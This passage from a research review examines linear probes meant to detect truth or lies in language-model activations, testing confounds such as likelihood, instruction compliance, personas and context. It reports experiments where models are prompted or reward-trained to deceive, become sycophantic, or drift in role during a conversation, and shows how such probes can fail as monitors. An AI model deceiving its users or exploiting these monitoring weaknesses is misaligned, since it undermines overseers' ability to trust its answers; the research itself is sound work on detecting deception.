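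von Klinski and colleagues used such contexts to test linear probes from earlier work, some of which their developers describe as detectors of lies or deception.

### Personas that deny the facts

The researchers had three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, play 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. The personas included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Star Trek's Federation. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once truthfully as a helpful assistant and once falsely as one of the personas, for a total of 8,916 answers.

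Averaged over personas, the honest answer was more likely in 83.1% of the pairs, with a range from 61.5% for a chemist who believed in phlogiston to 94.1% for a Nazi governor of New York. A probe that detected only how predictable an answer was would therefore pick the honest answer in about five pairs out of six.

A probe can identify the label from the system prompt alone, which sets the model's role, because every honest answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt. von Klinski and colleagues therefore also tested both answers after the persona prompt. The honest answer should be less likely there, since the model itself produced the false answer in that context, but they do not report the likelihoods. On Llama, the AUROC of a probe trained on the model's replies to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328 in this test.

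However, a persona prompt makes the honest answer less likely and also puts it in conflict with both the persona's beliefs and the instruction to play the persona. The researchers built a separate test for each of these changes to find out which ones matter.

### Rewarding wrong answers

The likelihood test is a game of yes-or-no questions about small numbers. A false answer earns one point and a correct answer earns none. In the published example, 14 of the first 16 replies are false, and the researchers then compare "Yes" and "No" as replies to the next question. The false reply had the higher likelihood for all 100 questions. Its mean log-likelihood was −0.001, which corresponds to a probability of 99.9%, compared with −4.383, or about 1.2%, for the correct reply. (These add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably because the figures are averages per token.)

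The table shows how well each probe ranked correct replies above false ones.

| What the probe learned from | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, with and without "not", as plain text | 0.982 | 0.956 | 0.592 |
| The same facts as chat replies | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.999 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.257 |
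| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.720 | 0.471 | 0.788 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.643 | 0.573 | 0.476 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.639 | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| True facts after "be honest" or "be untruthful" | 0.588 | 0.870 | 0.302 |
| True facts after "be honest" or "be dishonest" | 0.399 | 0.370 | 0.526 |

On Llama, both probes trained on true and false facts passed, as expected from the arithmetic of balanced training sets. The probes in the last two rows were trained only on true facts, so truth did not vary in their training data.

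von Klinski and colleagues conclude that many existing probes strongly track confounds such as likelihood or compliance with instructions. For likelihood, the scores do not support such a strong claim. The false reply was always the likelier one, so a probe that depended only on likelihood would score close to 0, and none did. A score near 0.5 could mean that truth and likelihood almost cancel, or that the probe responds to neither of them in this unfamiliar format.

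The test is also easy to pass without judging the facts. Before each reply, the prompt gives the correct answer under the heading "Factual assessment". A probe could succeed by detecting whether the reply matches that line, even if the model could not determine on its own whether 11 is prime.

### Correct answers in the wrong brackets

The compliance test consists of simple sums whose answers must be in a particular format. One prompt requires the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct reply, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false reply, "[11]", follows it. Other prompts require round brackets, so the type of bracket alone does not identify the correct reply.

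On Llama, the fact-trained probes ranked about nine in ten pairs in the wrong order, with AUROCs of 0.070 for plain text and 0.105 for chat replies. The other probes scored between 0.032 and 0.393, except the one based on "Are you being deceptive?", which reached 0.956. That probe is unreliable, though, because it scored 0.000 on a test where the prompt described a persona's private false belief.

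Likelihood alone is a poor explanation for these failures. The fact-trained probes ranked the replies correctly when the false one was nearly certain, so they give likelihood less weight than truth. A large enough gap in likelihood could still reverse their ranking, but there is no reason to expect one here, since both replies are unlikely, "(13)" because of its brackets and "[11]" because Llama can add 7 and 6. Von Klinski and colleagues report no likelihoods for these replies, so it isn't clear which is likelier.

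Compliance is therefore a separate confound, and negated statements do not remove it. In every training example for the chat version, the user asks the model to state a fact, so true statements comply with the request and false ones do not, whether or not they contain "not".

This cannot be the whole explanation, since the plain-text probe had no instructions in its training data and still failed. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models learn during post-training (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) to treat dishonesty itself as a breach of the rules. The format may also contribute, because a bare number in brackets is not a statement and may produce only a weak truth signal, which a modest response to the broken rule can outweigh.

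### A probe trained on disobedient answers

von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on three kinds of examples in equal proportions. Two were the usual affirmative and negated facts. In the third, the system prompt told the model to give the wrong answer, for instance always to answer "No", before a question such as whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers labeled "Yes" as honest and "No" as deceptive, although the model gave "No" more than 99% of the probability shared between the two.

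The new probe scored 1.000 on all three confound tests on Llama, and its lowest score on the Gemma models was 0.988. These high scores were partly to be expected, as the researchers acknowledge, because the new training examples make truth conflict with likelihood and compliance in the same way as the tests do.

The new examples could have overcorrected. For Marks and Tegmark's affirmative and negated city statements, the correlations between truth and likelihood add up to 0.22. If the correlation in the new examples is −1, the average across the three sets is −0.26, and a difference-of-means direction would include −0.52·v, where *v* is the likelihood direction. A probe using this direction would favour unlikely answers, which would help it on every test where the true answer is unlikely. This is only a rough guide because the actual probe uses logistic regression, but the possibility needs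 checking.

As a check, von Klinski and colleagues placed the same pairs of answers after the persona prompt, where the honest answer is unexpected, and after the assistant prompt, where it is expected.

| Probe, on Llama 3.3 70B | After the persona prompt | After the assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|
| New probe | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.901 | 0.986 |
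| Facts as chat replies | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Facts as plain text | 0.607 | 0.766 |
| True facts after "be honest" or "be dishonest" | 0.438 | 0.819 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.991 |

The new probe did almost equally well in both contexts, so it does not simply favour unlikely answers. This result is better evidence for a truth signal than the probe's perfect scores on the confound tests, because the questions and the form of the answers differ from those in its training data. The other probes did worse after the persona prompt, but the comparison cannot show how much of the drop comes from likelihood, because compliance and the persona's beliefs change along with likelihood.

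Other confounds probably exist, because on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on each of the three confound tests but only 0.171 on the persona answers after the persona prompt. The new probe also scored low in some cases, such as 0.693 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from the world of Harry Potter. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models learn so much about famous fictional worlds that facts about those worlds become entangled with facts about the real one.

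### Lies that the context expects

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a similar context but labeled the statements differently. They told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, then supplied true and false statements as its replies. Because the user would expect falsehoods, they counted the true statements as lies.

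Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored an AUROC of about 0.55 on these labels, which the researchers describe as a failure to generalise. But a probe that tracked factual truth perfectly would have scored 0, and one that perfectly tracked what the user expected would have scored 1, so 0.55 suggests a mixture of the two or no clear response to either.

A probe trained on the dishonest-persona labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, and would have scored about 0.72 if its training labels had been reversed. It had evidently learned something about factual truth, but with the opposite sign.

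A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, which required scoring true statements higher after an ordinary prompt and lower after the dishonest one. The probe by von Klinski and colleagues, which used the same language model, Llama, scored true answers higher even after instructions to give false ones. Llama's activations therefore contain enough information for a probe to learn either definition of honesty, and a probe's success mostly shows which definition was used to label its training data.

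Ying and colleagues also tested sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. They asked Llama science questions, then repeated them with an invented biography of an expert who preferred a particular answer. In a sycophantic example, the model switched from its original answer to the expert's. In the matching honest example, the same expert preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it.

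In both examples the model itself chose an answer that agrees with the user, so the answers should be roughly equal in compliance and likelihood. This is close to the matched endings that brain researchers have found hard to write. Probes trained on facts separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of only 0.62 after post-training, compared with 0.74 in the base model.

This result doesn't necessarily count against the probes, because the model's assessment may really have changed. The model abandoned its original answer on only 8.5% of questions, and did so more often when it had been unsure of that answer. If an expert's opinion is evidence, a lower score for the original answer could be correct.

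### Truth or the prescribed answer

A probe can score below chance in a deceptive context even if the activations still contain the truth. Jayabahu demonstrated this with a game in which the system prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the secret value and tell a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial, so neither letter consistently stands for 1.

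On ally trials, the true value is also the answer the task prescribes, so a probe trained only on these trials could be tracking either. On rival trials the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer is 1 minus its AUROC for truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered every rival falsely. In the final layer, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them. The ally-trained probe scored low because it had in effect become a nearly perfect detector of the prescribed answer, not because the model had learned to hide the truth.

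The ally-trained probe still ranked the true values correctly in the middle layers, but in one run its AUROC fell to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and 0.008 at layer 27. Jayabahu notes a similar result from 2024, when Mallen and colleagues found that middle layers usually reflected the correct answer and later ones sometimes followed the model's output.

The other probe's perfect score is limited evidence. That probe learned from about twice as many examples, including labeled deceptive ones, which someone monitoring an unfamiliar model may not have. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. When the model instead had to work out the value by comparing two quantities, the probe scored at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But in that version the model deceived rivals only some of the time.

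Another experiment shows that an apparent effect of context can come from the probe. Jayabahu tested 14 variants of an instruction telling Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, and trained a new probe on the ally trials for each variant. These probes' AUROCs on the rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained on one reference instruction scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across all the variants. For the variant with the largest gap, both probes classified the ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the single probe 0.986.

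### Changes during a conversation

A probe trained to withstand one misleading context can still fail in others. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) first prompted Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question falsely. A probe trained without this prompt soon scored false answers above true ones. The researchers then added examples with the prompt to the probe's training data, much as von Klinski and colleagues did with their instructions to answer wrongly.

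In one conversation, the model appeared to describe the spiritual power of chakras and finally declared itself a god. During this conversation, the improved probe still scored true answers higher on basic science questions, but it scored false answers higher on questions related to the conversation. A conversation about whether the model was conscious had the same effect, although the correct answers to such questions are less certain.

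The researchers replayed both conversations from existing text as if the model had written them, and this was enough to change the scores. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a related result for Qwen2.5-7B, in which the output of a fixed probe changed with the answer the model maintained during a dialogue.

Likelihood could explain the reversals, since a model that has called itself a god will probably continue in the same way. A change in what the model represents as true could also explain them. Lampinen and colleagues favour the idea that the model adapts to a role suggested by the conversation. Their probe cannot distinguish this explanation from likelihood, because the role determines which answers are likely.

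### Ordinary context

Context can also shift a probe's scores without deception or role-play. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) placed a relevant premise, labelled either correct or incorrect, before a statement. For example, they put the premise that December falls in New York's winter before a statement about when New York has its shortest days.

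Premises affected even the probes trained without them. In Llama2-7b, the most accurate of these probes gave statements that followed from the premise an average probability of 0.78 when the prompt described the premise as correct and 0.59 when it described it as incorrect. For statements that contradicted the premise, the averages were 0.24 and 0.41, respectively.

To measure errors, the researchers compared the shift caused by a relevant premise with the shift caused by text that should make no difference. If p(h) is the probe's probability for a statement on its own, p(h; q) its probability after the relevant premise and p(h; q′) its probability after an irrelevant one, the error is

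|p(h; q′) − p(h)| / |p(h; q) − p(h)|

A perfect probe would have an error of 0. The tested probe had an average error of 1.04 with premises made of random characters and 0.90 with premises that human annotators had not considered necessary. Irrelevant text therefore changed the probe's output about as much as relevant text did. Training with premises reduced these errors to 0.43 and 0.56 at the best layer.

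Some of this error may come from the model's own sensitivity to distracting context rather than from the probe, since the model's probabilities for the words "correct" and "incorrect" had errors of 0.96 and 0.90. The measure also ignores the direction of each shift, so random fluctuations count as much as a consistent bias.

Schouten and colleagues also moved the activations for a premise along the truth direction. Making the premise "less true" lowered the probability of statements that followed from it and raised the probability of statements that contradicted it, by up to about ten percentage points. The model thus seems to use the direction when it combines a premise with later text, which is evidence against the view that all sensitivity to context is noise.

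*How Context Shapes Truth* measures how far context rotates the truth direction. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the directions with and without context were almost perpendicular in early layers and most similar in the middle ones. Context that contradicted what the models had learned in training consistently rotated the direction more than context that agreed with it. In Llama's final layer, a contradictory passage rotated the direction 13 degrees more than an unrelated passage from the same dataset.

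These angles may reflect something other than truth. The researchers prompted the model to support each statement and, separately, to refute it, then compared the activations. Supporting a true statement counts as the true answer, so within each statement, the instruction completely determines whether the answer is true. A larger angle could mean that context changes how the model represents supporting or refuting a claim.

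### When a shift is an error

Whether a probe should respond to context depends on what its score is supposed to mean. Schouten and colleagues distinguish between scores that describe a statement's truth regardless of context, its truth if the context is reliable, and its truth after weighing the context against everything else the model has learned. If a prompt contains the false claim that December is not in New York's winter, a reader who accepts it should become less sure that New York's shortest days are in December, while a reader who knows better should ignore it. Both responses are coherent, so a shift in the score is not necessarily an error.

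It is more useful to ask whether the context gives any reason to think the statement is true or false. A relevant premise or an expert's opinion gives such a reason. Counterfactual sentences go further and change what the statement is about. For example, readers in Nieuwland and Martin's study imagined a past in which Russia reached the moon first. Random characters, a rule about brackets, and points awarded for wrong answers give no evidence either way. If they change a probe's ranking, the probe is wrong under all three definitions, unless the model no longer represents the facts correctly.

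Personas are harder to classify. An instruction to play a flat-earther gives no evidence about the Earth's shape, but it changes whose view the model is expressing. A probe whose output changes with the persona may detect that view correctly and still be useless for catching false answers, which is why von Klinski and colleagues define truth by what the ordinary assistant would say. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to models playing historical figures and adds that such probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

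Von Klinski and colleagues tested the same answers with the persona and assistant prompts. Such a comparison can show whether a probe's ranking depends on the context, but not why. To find out why, researchers need to vary likelihood, compliance and the speaker's viewpoint separately, and measure how likely each answer is in each context. Those likelihood measurements are still missing for the persona prompts and the bracket test.

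## False, anomalous and unfamiliar statements in model activations

Researchers train most truth probes on meaningful statements that are either true or false. Ordinary text also contains nonsense, reports of unlikely events, and claims about things a model has never encountered. Like false statements, these tend to have a low likelihood, so a signal that seems to mark falsehood may only mark oddness or unfamiliarity. Brain researchers faced part of this problem when they compared false sentences that called trains "white" with nonsensical ones that called them "sour".

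### Four degrees of possibility

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 beginnings of event descriptions for *Shades of Zero* and gave each one a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an inconceivable ending. An impossible event breaks a law of nature, but people can imagine it in a fictional world. An inconceivable event makes no literal sense in any world.

In one experiment, 149 people sorted the descriptions into the four categories, with "nonsense" as the label for the inconceivable ones. In another, 50 people rated how likely someone was to do the action described, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers measured the surprisal of each ending in several language models, averaged over its tokens. The last column of the table shows how much surprisal in Llama-3 70B rose from the category in the row above, after adjusting for how common the endings are.

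| Category | "Chilling a drink using..." | Sorted as intended | Rated likelihood | Rise in surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 | |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 | 1.16 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 | 1.40 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 | 1.30 |

People could usually tell the impossible from the inconceivable, but they rated both as almost certain not to happen, and the ratings did not differ reliably. Surprisal from all five neural models, which ranged from 124 million to 70 billion parameters, separated all four categories, including these two. A simpler model, which only counted word sequences in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens, did not reliably separate any neighbouring pair. If the surprisal figures are natural logarithms, a token becomes three to four times less probable with each step down the table.

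Part of the raw difference in surprisal may come from how common the endings are. The inconceivable endings were more common phrases than the others, and Hu and colleagues expected this to lower their surprisal. In their regressions, however, more common endings had higher surprisal than rarer ones in the same category. Averaging surprisal over tokens could explain this. A rare word often consists of several tokens, and the later ones are easy to predict from the first, which lowers the average. The figures in the table already account for frequency, so its effect doesn't undermine the main result.

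The likelihood of a description differs from the likelihood of the event it describes. A description can be unlikely because the event rarely happens or because the words don't make sense together. It can also be likely even if the event is impossible. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a wizard plucks a scale from his fire-breathing "dragon", and the last word is easy to predict although dragons don't exist.

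### Directions for possibility

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the same categories in activations. They turned the descriptions into sentences, such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer", and recorded the activations at the final full stop. For each pair of categories, they subtracted the activations of one sentence from those of its counterpart and averaged the results over all *n* pairs:

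v = (1/n) Σ (r₊ − r₋)

Here r₊ and r₋ are the activations for two sentences that differ only in their ending, such as "oven" and "freezer". The researchers call *v* a modal difference vector, after the philosophical term "modality", which covers what is possible or necessary. They calculated it by applying the difference-of-means method to matched pairs, and classified each new pair by checking which sentence's activations lay further along *v*.

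They tested the vectors on three other datasets, whose events were impossible or inconceivable for different reasons. The original inconceivable sentences used an abstract noun where a physical object belonged, while the new ones had lifeless things perform human actions, as in "The laptop bought the teacher".

In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors classified pairs at least as accurately as the total log probability of each sentence did, and sometimes much more accurately. Results were mixed in the smaller models, where log probabilities distinguished probable from inconceivable sentences more accurately than the vectors did.

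Some of the test pairs came from an EEG experiment by Vega-Mendoza and colleagues. In one pair, the first sentence said that a "traveler" had funded scientific research, which is odd but possible. The second said that a "microscope" had funded it, which is nonsense but uses a word associated with research. In such pairs, the nonsensical sentence systematically had a higher log probability, but the modal difference vectors usually identified the possible one. The vectors also worked on pairs with the same words in a different order, such as the pair about the teacher and the laptop. No other method that Lepori and colleagues tried succeeded on both types of pair.

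This is good evidence that activations represent whether a sentence makes sense separately from how likely it is, because a vector that tracked only likelihood should have favored the microscope. The test corresponds to the reversing control for truth probes, but it concerns sense rather than truth.

### How well the directions match people

People don't always agree with the researchers' categories, so Lepori and colleagues also tried to predict how many participants would choose each one. They fitted a logistic regression to the sentences' positions along three vectors, leaving out the sentence whose responses they wanted to predict. This worked better than regressions based on log probability, on random directions, or on the main directions along which activations vary in Wikipedia text. Log probability gave one number per sentence, but the other two baselines also had three, so the number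 of inputs doesn't explain the advantage.

The table gives the researchers' own examples, from a dataset in which people judged whether an event was possible. The predictions use Gemma-2-9B.

| "Someone is about to..." | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
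| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The vector between probable and improbable sentences correlated well with people's ratings of how likely an event was. The vector between impossible and inconceivable sentences correlated mainly with how easily people could picture the scene. The vector between improbable and impossible sentences is the most relevant to truth, since it should separate rare events from impossible ones. It is also the hardest to interpret, because it correlated with rated likelihood, ease of imagining, sense and grammar.

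This distinction appeared last as models got larger, as training progressed, and from one layer to the next. Models first separated inconceivable sentences from the rest. Hu and colleagues had found a similar order in surprisal during the training of another model, OLMo-7B. Its surprisal separated impossible sentences from inconceivable ones before it separated improbable sentences from impossible ones.

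Adding the vectors to a model's activations changed what it wrote. Gemma-2-2B normally continued "Someone measured the furniture using a" with a tape measure or a ruler, but with the vector for impossibility added, the continuation was a telescope or a microscope. The unmodified model assigned lower probability to the new text, and the lowest to text written with the vector for inconceivability. This ordering is weak evidence about what the vectors mean, because a longer vector disrupts the activations more, and the one for inconceivability may be longer.

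Neither study tested ordinary falsehoods such as "Zagreb is in Japan." That sentence makes sense and breaks no law of nature, so a model could represent everything these vectors capture without representing that the sentence is false.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* compares true and false statements about real cities, drugs and words with statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model has no information about Staakess, so it should treat the statement as neither true nor false. All three kinds of statement come in affirmative and negated versions. The researchers generated the made-up names from the letter sequences of real cities, countries, drugs, diseases and nouns, then removed any that turned up in databases or, for most types, web searches.

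An ordinary truth probe has no label for the third kind. To let such probes abstain, the researchers added conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to turn a score into a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set contained both "true" and "false", or neither, they counted the statement as "neither". This did not work well. A binary probe's training does not determine how it will score a statement about something invented, such as Staakess, and the three kinds of binary probe tested, including difference of means and Bürger's TTPD, often confidently classified such statements as true or false.

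The researchers' own method, sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), has a separate probe for each of the three labels. The probe for "true" learns in three steps:

- It treats the activations at all the tokens of a statement as one group with one label, and looks for a boundary that at least one token from each true statement crosses, while tokens from other statements stay behind it.
- It labels only the highest-scoring tokens of the true statements as positive, and only if they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia".
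- It trains an ordinary linear classifier on the relabelled tokens.

A final regression combines the three probes' scores into probabilities. Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, this method classified statements much better than the binary probes did, and it transferred best to new topics. But the binary probes were at a disadvantage, because their training data contained no "neither" statements. A simpler classifier that was trained on such statements, and used only the last token, did about as well as the full method on topics it was trained on. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from adding the third label.

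The researchers conclude from the angle between the "true" and "false" directions, which are not exact opposites, that models don't represent truth and falsehood symmetrically. The training could produce such an angle even if they did. Suppose that the average activations are *u* for true statements, −u for false ones and *w* for invented ones, with *w* perpendicular to *u*. If the groups are equally large, a difference-of-means probe that separates true statements from all the others has the direction

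u − ½(−u + w) = 1.5u − 0.5w

and the corresponding probe for false statements has the direction −1.5u − 0.5w. The cosine of the angle between them is

(|w|² − 9|u|²) / (|w|² + 9|u|²)

The cosine between the two directions is −0.8 if *w* is as long as *u*, and zero if *w* is three times as long. The directions can therefore be perpendicular even when true and false statements lie exactly opposite each other. sAwMIL uses a different kind of classifier, but it also trains each probe against a mixture of the other two groups.

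The researchers also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. They added a direction to the activations just before the answer, for example after "The city of Riga is in", and measured the change in the log probability of the correct answer compared with random tokens. The standardised effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL's "true" direction, 0.411 for TTPD and 0.155 for difference of means. But the correct country is also the most expected one, so a direction that made expected words more likely would pass the same test. A more informative test would compare the correct country with a false one that was initially just as likely.

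The clearest finding is that activations for statements about invented things differ from those for both true and false statements. This difference may signal that the model lacks information, as the researchers propose, or it may be a simpler response to unfamiliar strings of letters. Testing statements about real but obscure places, or about events after the model's training, would help decide between these explanations.

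### Familiar and unfamiliar inventions

Fiction offers a partial control, since Bikini Bottom is no more real than Staakess but appears in a great deal of text. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, added fictional cities, medicines and words to the same datasets and tested 21 models. They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it with fictional or invented statements also labelled true. They call it a retraction when the first probe classified a true statement as true and the second did not. The retraction rate is

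ρ = (true statements retracted) / (true statements that the first probe classified as true)

An early version of the study reported that relabelling invented statements changed up to 40% of truth judgments, while familiar fiction changed at most 8.2%. The current version reports much smaller effects, with median retraction rates below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions. Rates for individual models are almost always below 10%, so reporting medians instead of maxima does not fully explain the drop. Invented statements still tend to cause more retractions than fiction for medicines and definitions, but not consistently for cities.

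Even the current result provides little evidence about how stable the model's own assessment is, because only the probe's labels change while the model and its activations stay the same. The test is also lenient, because true statements keep the label "true" throughout and the new probe is still trained to classify them correctly. A harder test would check whether labeling invented statements as true makes the probe classify false statements as true too.

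Dies and colleagues ran a second version with prompts. They put 100 fictional or invented statements before a true one and asked the model whether the last statement was true, false or neither. This affected the answers much more. The table shows the median share of true statements that models called true without the added text but not with it.

| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Word definitions |
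|---|---|---|
| Invented, with names resembling real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with names resembling fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, correct within the story | 17% | 29% |

These answers may not reflect a loss of belief. A model that has just read 100 statements about nonexistent places may answer "neither" because that fits the preceding text, and the researchers counted "neither" as a retraction. It would be useful to know how many of the new answers were "false".

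Familiarity is also hard to separate from likelihood in this study. To check their categories, Dies and colleagues estimated familiarity from the average probability that a model gave to the words naming the things in a statement. True statements scored highest, followed by false ones, fiction and the invented statements. An effect of familiarity, measured this way, is also an effect of likelihood. In other material, the two can differ. "Paris" and "Japan" are both familiar, but "Paris is in Japan" is an unlikely sentence.

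### Falsehoods that a model has learned

A false statement can become both familiar and likely if enough text repeats it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers implanted false facts in language models, for instance by training them on generated documents that treated the facts as true. Probes could still distinguish the implanted facts from true ones, except when the implanted facts were among the most plausible.

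Training on such documents should raise the likelihood the model assigns to the false claim, so a probe that depended only on likelihood should have scored the implanted facts much like true ones. The remaining difference suggests that the probe also depends on something else. But an implausible claim probably starts out less likely than a true one and may remain so after training. Comparing implanted and true statements of equal likelihood would show whether likelihood alone explains the difference.

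If a probe scores a plausible implanted fact as true, it may be responding to the statement's likelihood rather than its truth, or the model may now represent the fact as true. In the second case, the probe has read the model correctly even though the statement is false. A similar doubt applies to natural training data labelled as true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* gives the example of the statement that Bissau is in Congo. The statement is false, but nobody knows whether a given model has learned where Bissau is. Probes trained on such labels learn what people know, which may differ from what the model represents.

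### Why common belief is harder to rule out

Researchers can calculate how likely a statement is and choose statements that are true but unlikely or false but likely. There is no similar calculation for how widely a statement is believed, which depends on whose beliefs count and would require a survey for each statement.

Balancing affirmative and negated statements doesn't remove it either. If activations carry common belief along a direction *z*, alongside truth (*u*) and likelihood (*v*), the earlier formula for the difference of means gains a third term:

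2u + [r(aff) + r(neg)]·v + [q(aff) + q(neg)]·z

Here *q* is the correlation between truth and common belief. In the Paris sentences, the likelihood term cancels, but *q* is 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The direction therefore becomes 2u + 2z, which weights truth and common belief equally.

Popular misconceptions can help separate truth from predictability when most texts get a fact wrong but the model gets it right, and such cases are presumably rare. Suppose many people wrongly think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, while most texts correctly name Canberra. A probe that favours Canberra is then not tracking public opinion, but it could still be tracking what texts agree on. If most texts repeat the mistake, the model may have learned it too, and a wrong score from the probe could reflect the model's lack of knowledge.

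*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* has models play historical figures and uses claims that were once widely accepted. The truth of these claims stays fixed while the relevant belief changes with the period. But playing a medieval physician also makes medieval medicine the expected thing to say, so belief and likelihood change together, which is consistent with the study's caution about likelihood.

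Obscure facts can help test whether a probe relies on public opinion. The medical dataset, for example, includes the true statement that the experimental drug PR-104 treats tumours. Few people have any opinion on this, so a probe that classifies many such statements correctly cannot be relying on public opinion. It could still rely on agreement among the texts that mention the drug. Ruling that out requires statements whose truth the model has to work out, such as sums that nobody has written down before. The probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on equations also worked on statements about cities, which is encouraging, but most people would accept their published example, "37 + 15 = 52", and many texts contain it. Sums with long, unfamiliar numbers would be a better test, provided the model can do the arithmetic.

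## Which controls probing studies use and omit

Brain researchers usually control for predictability before recording, by choosing sentences with suitable cloze probabilities. Researchers who train truth probes more often control for it afterwards, by looking for test material on which a probe that tracks likelihood would fail. Their controls therefore vary considerably between studies.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B answer more truthfully in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head, then shifted the outputs of the best heads in the "true" direction as the model generated text. They used 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, and the best probe classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly. Labeling every answer false would have been right about 56% of the time. The random split also put answers to the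 same question in both the training and the test data. Such answers often share wording, so it would help to know how well a classifier does when it sees only the wording.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used probes to examine implanted facts. For their strictest test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one model and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The implanted true facts are a useful control because, without them, a probe could succeed by detecting that a fact came from generated documents.

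The table compares these two studies with three from earlier sections. A dash means the main text describes no such control for the probes.

| Control | Li and colleagues | Marks and Tegmark | Slocum and colleagues | Ying and colleagues | von Klinski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated items | – | yes | – | mostly as false items | yes |
| Likelihood measured | only to score the model | yes | – | only to select items | yes |
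| Likelihood matched item by item | – | – | – | – | – |
| Likelihood reversed | partly, by choice of questions | yes, by negation | probably, by training | probably, by the prompt | yes, by the context |
| False compared with anomalous items | – | – | – | – | – |
| Wording-only baseline | – | – | – | – | – |
| Task or instruction varied | – | – | partly | yes | yes |

Several other studies use some of the same controls. Bürger and colleagues trained on negated statements and tested on lies told in role-play. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, also uses negated statements, and its invented names come close to providing a comparison of false and anomalous items. Burns and colleagues paired each statement with its opposite. Azaria and Mitchell tested their probe on a topic it had not seen, and Levinstein and Herrmann later added negated statements.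 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) varied the task, including role-play that gave the model a motive to deceive. But according to von Klinski and colleagues, one of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' training sets varies only the instruction, not the truth of the statements.

Negation is the most common of these controls, probably because researchers can add "not" to a template without writing new material. None of the five studies in the table describes matching true and false statements on likelihood or comparing false statements with nonsensical ones. Marks and Tegmark made the last word of their city statements uninformative, but a later study measured how well a classifier could perform using wording alone.

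### Entries that mean less than they seem to

Negated sentences are a control only if "not" appears equally often in true and false statements. In four of Ying and colleagues' five statement types, adding "not" was one way to make a true claim false, as in "Peter Pan cannot fly", so the word helps predict the label. If a third of the false statements contained "not" and no true ones did, a probe that detected only that word would reach an AUROC of 0.67. Their probes scored above 0.95, so the word can't fully explain their results, but it could have contributed. Their ethical statements don't have this problem, because "This is not wrong" is true of some actions and false of others.

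TruthfulQA partly controls for likelihood in Li and colleagues' study because its questions invite common misconceptions. LLaMA-7B gave a true answer the highest probability on only 25.7% of them, so a probe that followed likelihood alone would probably have done badly. However, Li and colleagues report this figure as a score for the model and don't compare likelihood with the probe's output.

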